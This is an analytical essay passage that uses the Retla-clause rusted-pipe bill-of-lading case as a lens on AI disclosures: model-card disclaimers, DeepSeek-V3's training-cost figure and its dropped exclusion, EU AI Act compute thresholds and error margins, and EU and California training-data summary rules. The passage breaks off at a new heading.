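In September 2008 the ship loaded steel pipes at Ulsan, South Korea, for Los Angeles, San Francisco and Vancouver. The shipper was a Korean company, Nexteel, and the buyer was Kurt Orban Partners. Weightmans' *Retla Clause* recounts that the survey before loading described the pipes as in apparent good order "with the following damage/exception" and then listed the exceptions over 16 pages. Typical entries were "partly rust stained" and "wetted before shipment by rain". The ship's master acknowledged these remarks, and the surveyors recommended copying them onto the mate's receipt and the bills of lading. A mate's receipt is the ship's record of what it took on board, and the carrier's office normally draws up the bills from it.

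According to Mondaq's *Breffka & Hehnke GmbH & Co KG and others v. Navire Shipping*, the mate's receipts referred to the surveyor's report for the condition of the cargo instead of repeating its remarks, and nobody attached the report. The booking note required the bills to conform to the mate's receipt. Nexteel asked for clean bills anyway and offered a letter of indemnity, a promise to cover any losses the carrier suffered by issuing them. The carrier's agent, Orion, signed 13 bills that did not mention the survey.

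Nexteel gained the most, because a seller with a claused bill often cannot get paid. According to the judgment in *The David Agmashenebeli* (2002, on BAILII), buyers' banks ordinarily reject such bills, and failing to produce clean ones may itself breach the sale contract. The carrier kept a customer, apparently at no risk. The buyer, which had seen only the bills, credited money against Nexteel's invoices when it could have rejected the pipes. Surveyors at the discharge ports found "moderate to severe" rust, and both sides accepted that the pipes had not deteriorated significantly at sea.

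The carrier's witnesses said they had believed the printed clause covered the rust and had taken the indemnity out of caution, as a last resort. Mr Justice Simon thought it much more likely that Nexteel had realised it would not be paid on claused bills and had persuaded the agent to issue clean ones. The indemnity weakened the carrier's case, since a carrier confident that its clause covered the rust would have had little need for one.

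### What the indemnity was worth

Carriers had known for half a century that such letters were unreliable. In the Court of Appeal's *Brown Jenkinson & Company Ltd v Percy Dalton (London) Ltd* (1957), a shipper sent 100 barrels of orange juice to the London docks, where a tally clerk recorded that they were "old and frail" and that some were leaking. The shipper's letter of indemnity described the leaks accurately and asked the carrier to issue clean bills that left them out "to avoid any misunderstanding with third parties". In cross-examination, a director of the firm that signed for the ship agreed that he had known the bill was false, and that shippers asked for clean bills because bankers were reluctant to lend against claused ones.

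The court refused to enforce the indemnity. Steamship Mutual's *Carriage of Steel* applies to *The Saga Explorer* the general principle that a carrier cannot recover under such a letter if it knew that the goods were not in good order. The letter can still be enforceable if the two sides genuinely disagree about whether the goods are damaged. The rules of the carrier's liability insurers also normally exclude claims that arise from a knowingly false description. A carrier that knowingly issues a false bill may therefore lose both its indemnity and its insurance.

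Carriers still accept the letters. Skuld's *Rusted steel cargo* (2014), a liability insurer's advice to shipowners, describes them as in daily use throughout the world, because an owner who wants repeat business from a steel shipper is usually forced to accept them. Skuld supplies a standard form for the letters but warns that they are unenforceable in many jurisdictions.

### The American decision

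The printed clause is named after Retla, an American carrier. In *Tokio Marine & Fire Insurance Company, Ltd. v. Retla Steamship Company* (1970), the Ninth Circuit considered a cargo of pipe that Retla had carried from Yokohama to Los Angeles. Retla's tally clerks had written "heavy rusty" against all the irrigation pipe and "wet before loading" against all the plumbing pipe, but the bills left these notes out. Their small print described the goods as in apparent good order, and a statement in capitals added that for iron and steel this phrase did not mean free of visible rust or moisture. If the shipper asked, Retla would issue a substitute bill that dropped this definition and included the clerks' notes.

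The buyer, Barnett, paid on the bills without knowing about the rust. It spent $3,266 cleaning the irrigation pipe and lost another $453.50 on the plumbing pipe. Everyone agreed that Retla had not caused the rust, so Barnett's insurer could win only by holding Retla to a statement that the pipe had been sound.

The court read the bill as a whole and held that, with the clause in it, the bill made no statement about rust. The clause was the most conspicuous text on the page, and Barnett was an experienced importer who could not reasonably have taken the bill as a promise of rust-free pipe. The American statute that enacts the Hague Rules requires a carrier to state the condition of the goods "on demand of the shipper", and Mitsubishi, the shipper, had neither made that demand nor asked for the substitute bill.

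The Ninth Circuit drew support from an earlier Privy Council case about sugar, in which a carrier had left the words "many bags stained, torn and resewn" off its bill. A stamp in the bill's margin stated that the carrier had signed under a guarantee to produce the ship's clean receipt. The Privy Council held that any businessman would understand from the stamp that the goods might not be clean. The comparison is weaker than the Ninth Circuit thought, because the stamp gave the reader a reason to ask about that particular cargo, while Retla's clause was part of the standard form.

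The offer of a substitute bill has drawn the most criticism. Michael Sturley, an American maritime lawyer whom Mr Justice Simon quoted at length, argued that a shipper would be unlikely to take it up, because the shipper already knows about the rust and stands to lose its payment if the bill mentions it. In *Dorsid Trading Company v. SS ROSE* (1972), which concerned another Retla bill with the same clause, the Southern District of Texas also found no evidence that the shipper had asked for a substitute. Sturley also objected that the Hague Rules were meant to stop carriers from using printed reservations to escape responsibility for descriptions of the cargo, and that the *Retla* decision let them do it again.

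In the court's defence, Barnett could have made a substitute bill a condition of the purchase, since the original bill stated in capitals that one was available. But an importer who sees the same notice on every bill for steel has no more reason to ask about one cargo than another.

### Why the English court disagreed

Zhao (2013), in *Retla clause on bill of lading*, identified the difficulty that such a clause creates. If a carrier redefines "good order" instead of listing the damage it has seen, it is unclear whether it has said nothing about the goods or something false. The Ninth Circuit had decided that the carrier said nothing about them, while Mr Justice Simon decided that what it said was false.

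He started from the master's duty to form an honest and reasonable non-expert view of the cargo's appearance. The carrier argued that the clause excluded all surface rust, however bad, from the description. He replied that this "would rob the representation as to the good order and condition" of all effect. He read the clause together with the statement it qualified, and concluded that the clause covered only the superficial oxidation that any steel cargo picks up from the atmosphere. He also rejected the American reasoning about substitute bills, because Nexteel had asked for cleaner bills rather than fuller ones, as Sturley's argument would predict.

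The evidence showed that the rust on these pipes went well beyond what the clause covered. The CML CMI Database reports the judge's finding that the bills should at a minimum have described the pipes as "rust spotted" or "partly heavily rusted". Orion had signed at Nexteel's request, and the court found that the carrier knew the statements were untrue and intended the buyer to rely on them. The misrepresentation was therefore fraudulent, which raised a presumption that the statements had influenced the buyer. The carrier failed to rebut it. The loss was agreed at US$430,996.19, according to the Law Gazette's *Bill of lading*, and the total award was US$458,655.69. It went to the agents of the buyer's German insurers, who had already compensated the buyer.

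The carrier obtained permission to appeal but did not go ahead. Skuld concluded that English courts now treat the clause as having no legal effect. That goes too far, because the judge called the clause a legitimate clarification and left it in force for ordinary rust. Skuld also advised owners whose shippers insist on clean bills to put the bills under American law and courts, where the clause still works. This may be sound advice for an owner, but the buyer then has to read the jurisdiction clause to find out what "good order" means.

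The clause was literally true, since the pipes were not free of visible rust. It misled the buyer because the carrier knew about the rust on these pipes but used a clause about steel in general. The same clause would have appeared on a bill for pipes with a harmless orange film, so the buyer could not tell which kind it was paying for. A general warning would have been honest if the carrier had never seen the pipes, much as "said to contain" is honest for a sealed box. Since the carrier had seen them, it could have prevented the deception by attaching the survey.

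### When a clause carries information

How much a reader can learn from a clause depends on how often it appears on good cargo and how often on bad. In this invented example, a buyer handles 1,000 shipments of steel, 100 of them badly rusted, so the buyer starts with a 10% suspicion that any one shipment is bad. The table compares a clause that carriers print on 90% of sound and rusted shipments alike with one that they print on 5% of the sound shipments and 60% of the rusted ones.

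| | Clause on 90% of both | Clause on 5% of sound, 60% of unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Sound shipments with the clause | 810 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Unsound shipments with the clause | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Chance that a shipment with the clause is unsound | 90 ÷ 900 = 10% | 60 ÷ 105 = about 57% |
| Chance that a shipment without it is unsound | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% | 40 ÷ 895 = about 4% |

The widespread clause doesn't change the buyer's estimate of the chance that the cargo is unsound. The selective clause raises that estimate to about 57%, and its absence is mildly reassuring. Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the ratio of the two rates. The selective clause is 12 times as common on unsound cargo as on sound cargo (60% against 5%), so odds of 1 to 9 that the cargo is unsound become 12 to 9. For the widespread clause the ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 9.

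A qualifier therefore informs a reader about a particular cargo only if its use depends on the facts of that cargo. Large capitals make a buyer more likely to read the clause, but they do not make it more informative about the cargo. Retla argued that its clause gave notice that the pipe "may or may not" have been rusty, which any buyer of steel pipe already knows.

Banking rules make matters worse by favouring wording that tells a buyer less. Under *International Standard Banking Practice*, guidance from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a bill that states "packaging is not sufficient for the sea journey" is not clean, but one that states the packaging "may not be sufficient" is clean, and the bank can pay. The ICC Banking Commission's *Consolidated final Opinions of the Banking Commission, July 2024* (2024) applied the same test to a bill marked "Cargo Conditions As Per Survey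 Report", which a bank had refused because nobody had supplied the report. The Commission said the refusal was invalid because the words declared no defect, and that the bank should have disregarded the report even if somebody had presented it.

Banks have a decent reason for this, because their staff check documents and cannot investigate cargo. But the rule gives shippers a strong reason to prefer "may" to "is". A carrier that used the selective clause shown in the table would soon face requests to delete it or to print it on every bill.

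### In defence of the printed clause

Standard clauses also have a legitimate use. Most untreated steel carries some rust when it ships. Mondaq's *Retla clauses and when to clause bills in the steel trade* distinguishes between surface rust caused by fresh water, which comes off easily and seldom lowers the cargo's value, and rust formed in salt conditions, which can pit the metal and even reduce it to scrap. If carriers claused every bill for surface rust, banks would refuse payment for good steel. Mr Justice Simon accepted that this would interfere widely with international trade.

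If nearly every steel bill carried a remark about rust, buyers would learn to skip the remarks and miss the serious ones. On the English reading, a printed clause can cover ordinary rust on every bill, and the carrier adds a specific note when the rust is worse. The buyer then learns something from whether the bill has a note.

The distinction is weakest for rust between superficial and deeply pitted, which the judge admitted is hard to describe. Skuld says there is no general standard for how much rust is acceptable. Surveys before loading help. *Steel Cargo Pre Load Surveys* (2024), a circular from the American Club, another insurer, requires the surveyor to record any rust and make recommendations to the master. The master still has to judge doubtful cases, but one who does so honestly is in a very different position from Orion.

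### The same disclaimer on every model card

AI developers publish model cards, documents that describe what a model is for, how they tested it and where it fails. Suppose every card carried the sentence "This model may produce inaccurate or biased output." A newcomer could learn something useful about AI models from it, but it wouldn't help a customer choose between two models, because both cards would carry it. The same would be true of "may include personal data" if every developer wrote it in their training-data summaries.

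The sentence is honest as long as it covers only ordinary errors. But suppose a developer's own tests show that a model gets the dose wrong in one in five questions about children's medicines, and the model's card has only the general warning. The developer is then in much the same position as the carrier at Ulsan. It knows a specific fact but has published only a general sentence, so readers cannot tell this card from the card of a model without the problem. The developer does not need a letter of indemnity, because it is both the shipper that wants the clean document and the carrier that signs it.

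Offering "further details on request" would help more than Retla's substitute bill did, if customers can make the request. Citing an unpublished evaluation report would be more like writing "as per survey report".

Developers also have a commercial reason to describe defects only in general terms. The first to list a serious defect may lose customers to a competitor whose model has the same defect but whose card doesn't mention it, just as a shipper with an honest bill may lose its payment. Cards could partly remedy this by stating what their developers treat as ordinary. If a card promises to list every type of question on which the model failed more than 2% of the developer's tests, and names the types tested, readers can infer something from what the card leaves out. The developer can also be caught if the promise is false.

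## Training compute: DeepSeek-V3's figure and the EU's estimates

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek declared the chip hours used to train its DeepSeek-V3 model, priced them at US$5.576 million, and stated what that price excluded. The stated exclusion was much more specific than a general warning on a model card, but other writers then repeated the price without it. EU rules now call for a similar figure for training compute from some developers and allow an error of 30%. That margin matters most when the figure is close to a legal threshold.

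### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the training into three stages. Pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of general text, took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000 chip-hours. Post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant, took 5,000. The total is 2.788 million chip-hours.

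The report calculates the dollar figure by multiplying the hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, so it is not a sum that DeepSeek paid. Elsewhere the report refers to "our cluster" of 2,048 chips. At $4 an hour, the figure would be $11.2 million.

According to the sentence after the total, the costs cover only the model's official training and exclude "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a system to find out how much it contributes.

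This is a scope qualifier, so DeepSeek could honestly use it even though it knew the facts first-hand. The part it chose to report is useful to, for example, a developer that already has DeepSeek's finished recipe and data and wants to know what one run costs. An investor who wants to know what it takes to build such a model from nothing needs a different number, which DeepSeek's report does not give.

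The excluded work could easily have cost more than the official training run. A cluster of 2,048 chips provides about 17.9 million chip-hours a year, and the run used 16% of that. If DeepSeek had the cluster for a full year and kept it busy, the other 15.2 million hours would have cost about $30 million at the same hourly price. This is only an illustration because DeepSeek may have had the cluster for less time or used other chips as well.

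### How the exclusion was lost

DeepSeek's own document was the first to give the figure without the exclusion. Its abstract gives 2.788 million chip-hours for the model's "full training" and mentions no exclusion. The caption of the cost table includes the assumed rental price but not the exclusion. Somebody could therefore copy the figure accurately from either place and still leave out the exclusion.

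*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a review of language models, gives the cost as approximately $5.5 million without mentioning any exclusions. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) gives $5–6 million and compares it with approximately $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. By those figures, DeepSeek's model looks about 18 times cheaper, but the paper does not state what the $100 million covers. If it includes research and failed runs, the comparison is between one training run and a whole research programme. The same paper attaches the DeepSeek figure to DeepSeek-V3-0324, a version released in March 2025. The figure comes from a December 2024 report, so it can't include any training that DeepSeek added for the March version.

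The effect on investors is harder to establish. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a single day after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, a newsletter analysis written after the company's next major release. The missing exclusion may have contributed, but the V3 report had been public for about a month by then, and investors were also reacting to what R1 could do. The share price doesn't show how much of the fall came from mistaking the cost of one run for the cost of the whole project.

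DeepSeek's exclusion was probably easier to miss because it came a sentence after the number, and readers tend to quote a number without the text around it. On Maersk's receipt for the tuna, "said to contain" was on the same line as the 206 loins, so a clerk who copied the entry would have copied the hedge too. DeepSeek's figure would have been harder to misquote if it had been written as "$5.6 million for the final run only".

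### Checking the figure from outside

An outsider can test part of DeepSeek's declaration with arithmetic. Training a standard language model takes about six operations for every parameter and every token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same approximation:

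C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula is for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token through only some of the network. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, so 37 billion is the right value for P. Using all 671 billion would make the answer 18 times too large. The report gives D as 14.8 trillion pre-training tokens.

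6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing this compute by the declared chip time shows whether the chips could have done the work. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, which works out to about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. The Commission's guidelines list the H100's theoretical peak as 989 trillion. If the H800 has the same peak, DeepSeek's chips ran at about 35% of it. Real training never reaches the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, so 35% is quite believable.

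The check would have caught a gross falsehood. Chips running at their full 16-bit peak would have needed about 920,000 hours for this much arithmetic. DeepSeek did some of the work in 8-bit numbers, which chips of this generation can process about twice as fast, so the minimum is nearer 460,000. If the report had declared 300,000 hours, an outsider could have shown the claim to be physically impossible. A claim of 1.2 million would have implied 77% of the 16-bit peak, which is possible with 8-bit arithmetic but would have warranted close questioning.

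This check would miss smaller falsehoods. DeepSeek published the model's weights, so anyone can count the parameters, but the token and hour counts both come from DeepSeek. A developer that knows the formula can invent two false numbers that agree, much as the shipper in the *Daewoo* case could have declared the true weight of its cement blocks.

The check also cannot detect runs that the developer left out. If DeepSeek had tried ten full-sized runs and abandoned nine, the calculation would omit both the arithmetic and the hours for those nine, and the chips would still appear to have run at 35%. Similarly, weighing a sealed container can show that it is too light to hold the declared copper, but not how many other containers the shipper has.

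Published weights can hold other physical evidence. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) recovered traces of models' starting values from before training and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, whose export to China the United States restricts. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the researchers confirmed the match on physical chips. They say the matches support, but don't prove, the inference that the developers also trained the models on Blackwell. The method can't measure how many chip-hours the training took.

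DeepSeek has also declared enough about its 2026 models for outsiders to estimate their training compute. NVIDIA lists 49 billion active parameters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 13 billion for V4-Flash, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that they were trained on 33 trillion and 32 trillion tokens, respectively. The formula gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V4-Pro, three times the figure for V3, and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for V4-Flash. Franzen (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that the newer V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters. That is the total for the whole mixture of experts, and estimating compute with the formula requires the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens.

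### What belongs in the total?

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) make the most direct criticism of DeepSeek's figure, which they call misleadingly low. They point out that V3 learned partly by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The teacher came from DeepSeek's R1 series, and the $5.6 million excluded the cost of training it. They conclude that the actual costs behind V3 were "much greater".

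Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's own report, which describes the distillation a few paragraphs from the cost. This is good evidence that the figure omits something, but not of how much. DeepSeek had not published the teacher model's cost, so "much greater" is an inference. Casper and colleagues also do not mention that the report stated an exclusion. In their defence, the exclusion names research and experiments, and a reader would not easily guess that "prior research" included a second model used to train the first.

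They propose seven principles for regulators that use cost or compute as a trigger for legal duties. The main one is that a developer should count everything it spent on the project, including work that did not directly produce the final model. They would exempt resources that other people have made openly available, since tracing their cost is often impossible and anybody can use them. They would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering abuse material out of the training data, so that developers don't have a reason to do less of it.

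Developers could use each exemption to report less compute. A developer could release its own half-finished model openly, then download it again as a free resource. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything the same developer released within, for example, the previous six months. A developer could also describe ordinary improvements to a model as safety work. Or it could pay people to write training data instead of generating it by machine, which raises the cost but lowers the compute, so Casper and colleagues want separate thresholds for cost and compute. As a general safeguard, they propose an itemised report that an auditor can check, with a justification for every estimate and exemption.

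The EU chose differently on the items that matter most for DeepSeek. The table compares what DeepSeek included in its price with what each set of rules would count.

| Activity | DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million | Casper and colleagues | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning to improve the model | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Exploratory experiments | Left out | Counted, though basic research is a grey area | Left out if people only learned lessons from them |
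| Training a teacher model | Left out | Counted, unless it was another developer's open model | Left out |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded data | Not stated | Counted | Counted |
| Safety testing | Not stated | Left out if done only to reduce risk | Left out if purely diagnostic |

The EU's guidelines therefore allow both of the exclusions that made DeepSeek's figure so low. Leaving out experiments is easy enough to defend, because the EU uses compute as a rough guide to what a model can do, and a failed experiment contributes to the finished model only through what the researchers learned from it. A regulator would also struggle to decide which of a company's experiments belonged to which model.

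The exemption for teachers is harder to justify on that reasoning, because the purpose of distillation is to pass the teacher's abilities to the student. In an invented example, a developer uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a teacher that it never releases, 2 × 10²³ to generate training data with it, and 8 × 10²⁴ to train a student. The student's total is 8.2 × 10²⁴ under the EU guidelines and about 3.8 × 10²⁵, more than four times as much, under the principles proposed by Casper and colleagues.

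One reasonable argument for the exemption is that a single teacher model may train twenty students, and counting its full compute toward each would place small, cheap models among the most heavily regulated. The teacher might also be subject to the rules. The guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product for others. A regulator could argue that teaching a commercial model is such a process, though the guidelines don't address that argument.

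The EU is stricter in requiring a developer that starts from existing weights to include the compute that went into them, even if another company released them for free.

### A threshold at 10²⁵

Under the EU's AI Act, the law that these guidelines interpret, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do serious harm across the EU's market. Its provider (the company that puts it on the market) must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence and meet these duties while the Commission decides.

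The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will reach it. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the guidelines tell them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts. The first declaration may therefore be a forecast. It must give the compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider worked it out.

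Providers can use the formula based on parameters and tokens, or they can multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed the chips achieved. They can also choose another method, as long as the result is, "in the providers' best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They must document their assumptions and uncertainties.

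DeepSeek-V3 shows why some margin is necessary. Its 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training would come to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the 50% of peak speed that the Commission assumes in its examples. The formula based on parameters and tokens gives 3.3 × 10²⁴. The first result is 44% higher because an outsider has to guess what fraction of peak speed the chips reached, which DeepSeek could have looked up.

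If a provider declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with a margin of 30% either way, the true value lies between 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.17 × 10²⁵, so the model could be on either side of the 10²⁵ threshold. The same is true of any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵. The guidelines use the central figure, so a provider whose estimate is below the threshold does not have to notify yet, but it must monitor its compute closely during and after training.

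The 30% margin does not let a provider avoid the Act's duty by declaring less compute than its logs record. The duty depends on the compute actually used, and arises once the provider has met the threshold or knows that it will. If the logs already record 1.1 × 10²⁵, a declared 9 × 10²⁴ is accurate to within 30%, but the duty still applies. The guidelines allow the margin because precise estimates can be difficult. A provider with the logs, like a carrier that has looked inside the box, does not have that difficulty.

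An outside estimate of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's compute, 9.7 × 10²⁴, covers only pre-training and falls 3% short of the threshold. The Decoder reports that distillation had a central role in V4's post-training. The EU would not count the compute used to train any teacher models, but would count the compute used to fine-tune the student and to generate any private data for it. It wouldn't take much of either to add 3%. But the outside estimate could itself be wrong by more than 3%, so this doesn't show that DeepSeek crossed the threshold or planned to stop just below it.

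An error of 30% would not move the largest developers' models below the threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a similar threshold proposed in the United States would burden smaller developers. He put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times higher. The margin of error matters for smaller companies and for unusually efficient ones, which may be the developers a regulator knows least about.

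### When a company does not know

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the new model if its own training used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. But the original developer may never have published how much compute it used.

Under the guidelines, a company that cannot be expected to know the original model's compute, and cannot estimate it, uses a substitute limit. If the original model counts as a systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²², because 10²³ is roughly where the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

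Both substitutes are deliberately low. Suppose the original is a leading model that used 10²⁷ FLOP. A company that knew this could spend 3.3 × 10²⁶ on modifying it before becoming a provider. A company that did not know would reach its limit at 3.3 × 10²⁴, a hundred times sooner. Ignorance almost never helps the company, because a model normally has to exceed 10²⁵ or 10²³ to be in the relevant group at all. (The Commission can place a smaller model in the systemic-risk group by name, and then the substitute could be the more generous limit.)

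This seems a better way to treat ignorance than the one in the *Stournaras* case. The EU accepts "we do not know" as an honest answer but gives the company a reason to find out. Its approach also makes a developer's public declarations useful to others. DeepSeek published V3's active parameter count and the number of training tokens, so a company that modifies V3 can estimate the original's compute at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and use a limit of 1.1 × 10²⁴. If DeepSeek had published neither, the limit might have been 33 times lower.

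### Which of these can a reader test?

DeepSeek's scope qualifier is the most useful to an outside reader. Within its limits, the claim gives an exact number of hours, the type of chip and the number of tokens. The reader can compare those numbers with one another and with the physical limits of the hardware. The reader can't test anything outside the qualifier's limits, but can at least learn from a good exclusion what to ask about. DeepSeek's exclusion would have been better if it had named the teacher model.

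An estimate with a stated margin has the advantage that it can be shown to be wrong. If a provider declares 9 × 10²⁴ and its chip logs add up to 1.5 × 10²⁵, the error is larger than the 30% margin. But only somebody with the logs can discover this, and the words "best judgement" mean that an honest provider might still miss by more than 30%. The margin can also get lost, as DeepSeek's exclusion did. The guidelines' own example of a notified figure is 2.3 × 10²⁵, which looks accurate to within a few per cent, although the true value could be anywhere from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10²⁵.

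A reader can test a declaration of ignorance about a model only by checking whether the speaker really did not know, which usually requires access to the speaker's files.

Uncertainty about a model's training compute is much more credible from an outsider than from the model's developer. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the compute behind models it did not train. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that Epoch had identified at least 201 models above the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that had possibly crossed it, so more than a third of the candidates were uncertain. A Commission spokesperson told the same outlet that companies should find it fairly easy to assess whether the rules cover their models. Both statements can be true, because Epoch has to work from whatever developers publish, while each company has its own records.

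### Who may see the records

The public cannot inspect the calculations behind a notification, because the Commission must keep what it learns through supervision confidential to protect trade secrets. Outside readers therefore depend on the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, to check the calculations.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had strong powers on paper. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that it can demand documents from any provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate a model directly, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider that fails to make a required notification, and can classify the provider's model as a systemic risk without one.

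Of these powers, only the demand for documents is much use for checking compute. An evaluation can show what a model can do, but not how many operations went into training it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation, including the computing resources they used, and hand it over on request. Developers that release a model under a genuinely free and open licence are exempt unless the model is a systemic risk. A developer that declares an open model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the systemic-risk threshold, is therefore exempt from keeping the records that would show whether that figure is right. The AI Office can still ask questions, but the answers may be less detailed.

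The AI Office also seems unlikely to begin with compute. The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal technical discussions with providers and keep its formal powers in reserve. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026. They went to more than 30 companies and concentrated on subjects other than compute, as the title of Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* indicates. The office is also short of staff. Christoph cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

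Pour Demain also signed a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders. According to the summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the signatories complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute.

For AI training, the nearest equivalent to the port's verified gross mass in the copper case would be the billing records of a cloud company that rented out the chips. The EU guidelines do not require providers to obtain any such outside record. Requiring one would also be difficult when a developer runs its own chips, as DeepSeek's reference to "our cluster" suggests it did for V3, because the only measurements of the run would be the developer's own.

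## Training-data summaries in the European Union and California

Providers report their training compute to the European Commission in confidence, but they must describe their training data publicly. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, using a form from the AI Office. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a similar summary on their websites. Although developers assembled most of this data themselves, as a packer fills a container, they hedge many of their answers with "may".

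### The European form

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and its instructions. According to the AI Act's preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed". The form therefore covers every stage of training but requires much more detail about some sources than others.

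| Source of data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one and a link to it ("large" means more than 3% of the public data of that type) |
| Private datasets | Whether it has licences from rightsholders, and for what types of data; the names of other private datasets only if they are publicly known |
| Web crawling | Its crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the months of collection, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
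| Users | Whether it trained on people's use of the model or of its other services, and which services |
| Other AI models | The names of models that generated training data, or a description if they are not on the market |
| Anything else | A description, for example of books it scanned or data that it paid people to write |

Small companies can list fewer domains (the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower). Every provider must also explain how it respects website owners' opt-outs and removes illegal content.

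The provider reports the size of each type of data by ticking one of three bands. The bands for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle band covers a ten-thousandfold range and the top one has no upper limit, so DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would fall in the same band as a dataset ten times as large. The policy group Open Future criticised the Commission for accepting such broad ranges in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

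A provider can write "not known" on the form if it doesn't know when somebody else collected a public dataset. If a model was on the market before 2 August 2025 and its provider cannot recover some of the required information despite its best efforts, the provider must state what is missing and justify the gap.

The duty to publish began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and older models have until 2 August 2027. It applies to free and open models too. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, demand corrections, and seek the same turnover-based fines as for compute. It will not check whether a developer used a particular book or photograph. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer rightsholders who ask about domains missing from the list. These rightsholders want the fuller document but have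 no right to it under the form, whereas the shipper could have asked for Retla's substitute bill but did not want it.

### California's twelve items

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and, under the California Civil Code's *Civil Code section 3111*, covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. The law firm Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) sets out the 12 items that a developer must cover. Six call for a description:

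- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
- how many data points they contain, for which a range is enough;
- what types of data point they contain;
- when the developer or others collected the data;
- when the developer first used it.

The other six are questions beginning with "whether", and "may" is a poor answer to any of them. The developer must disclose whether the data includes material protected by copyright, trademark or patent; whether the developer bought or licensed the data; whether the data includes personal information; whether it includes aggregate consumer information (roughly, data about groups of consumers); whether the developer cleaned or modified the data; and whether the developer used synthetic data.

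The statute requires only a "high-level summary", which it does not define. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier draft required "a description", but legislators weakened the wording after opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and unclear definitions. They later also allowed general ranges for the number of data points.

AB 2013 names no enforcer and sets no penalty. Shen and colleagues expect the state's Attorney General to use California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue under the same law, but only if they lost money because the developer failed to disclose something. An author whose loss came from the training itself would have to sue under copyright law. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training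 data?* that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce AB 2013. No enforcement action appears to have followed yet.

### Grading the summaries

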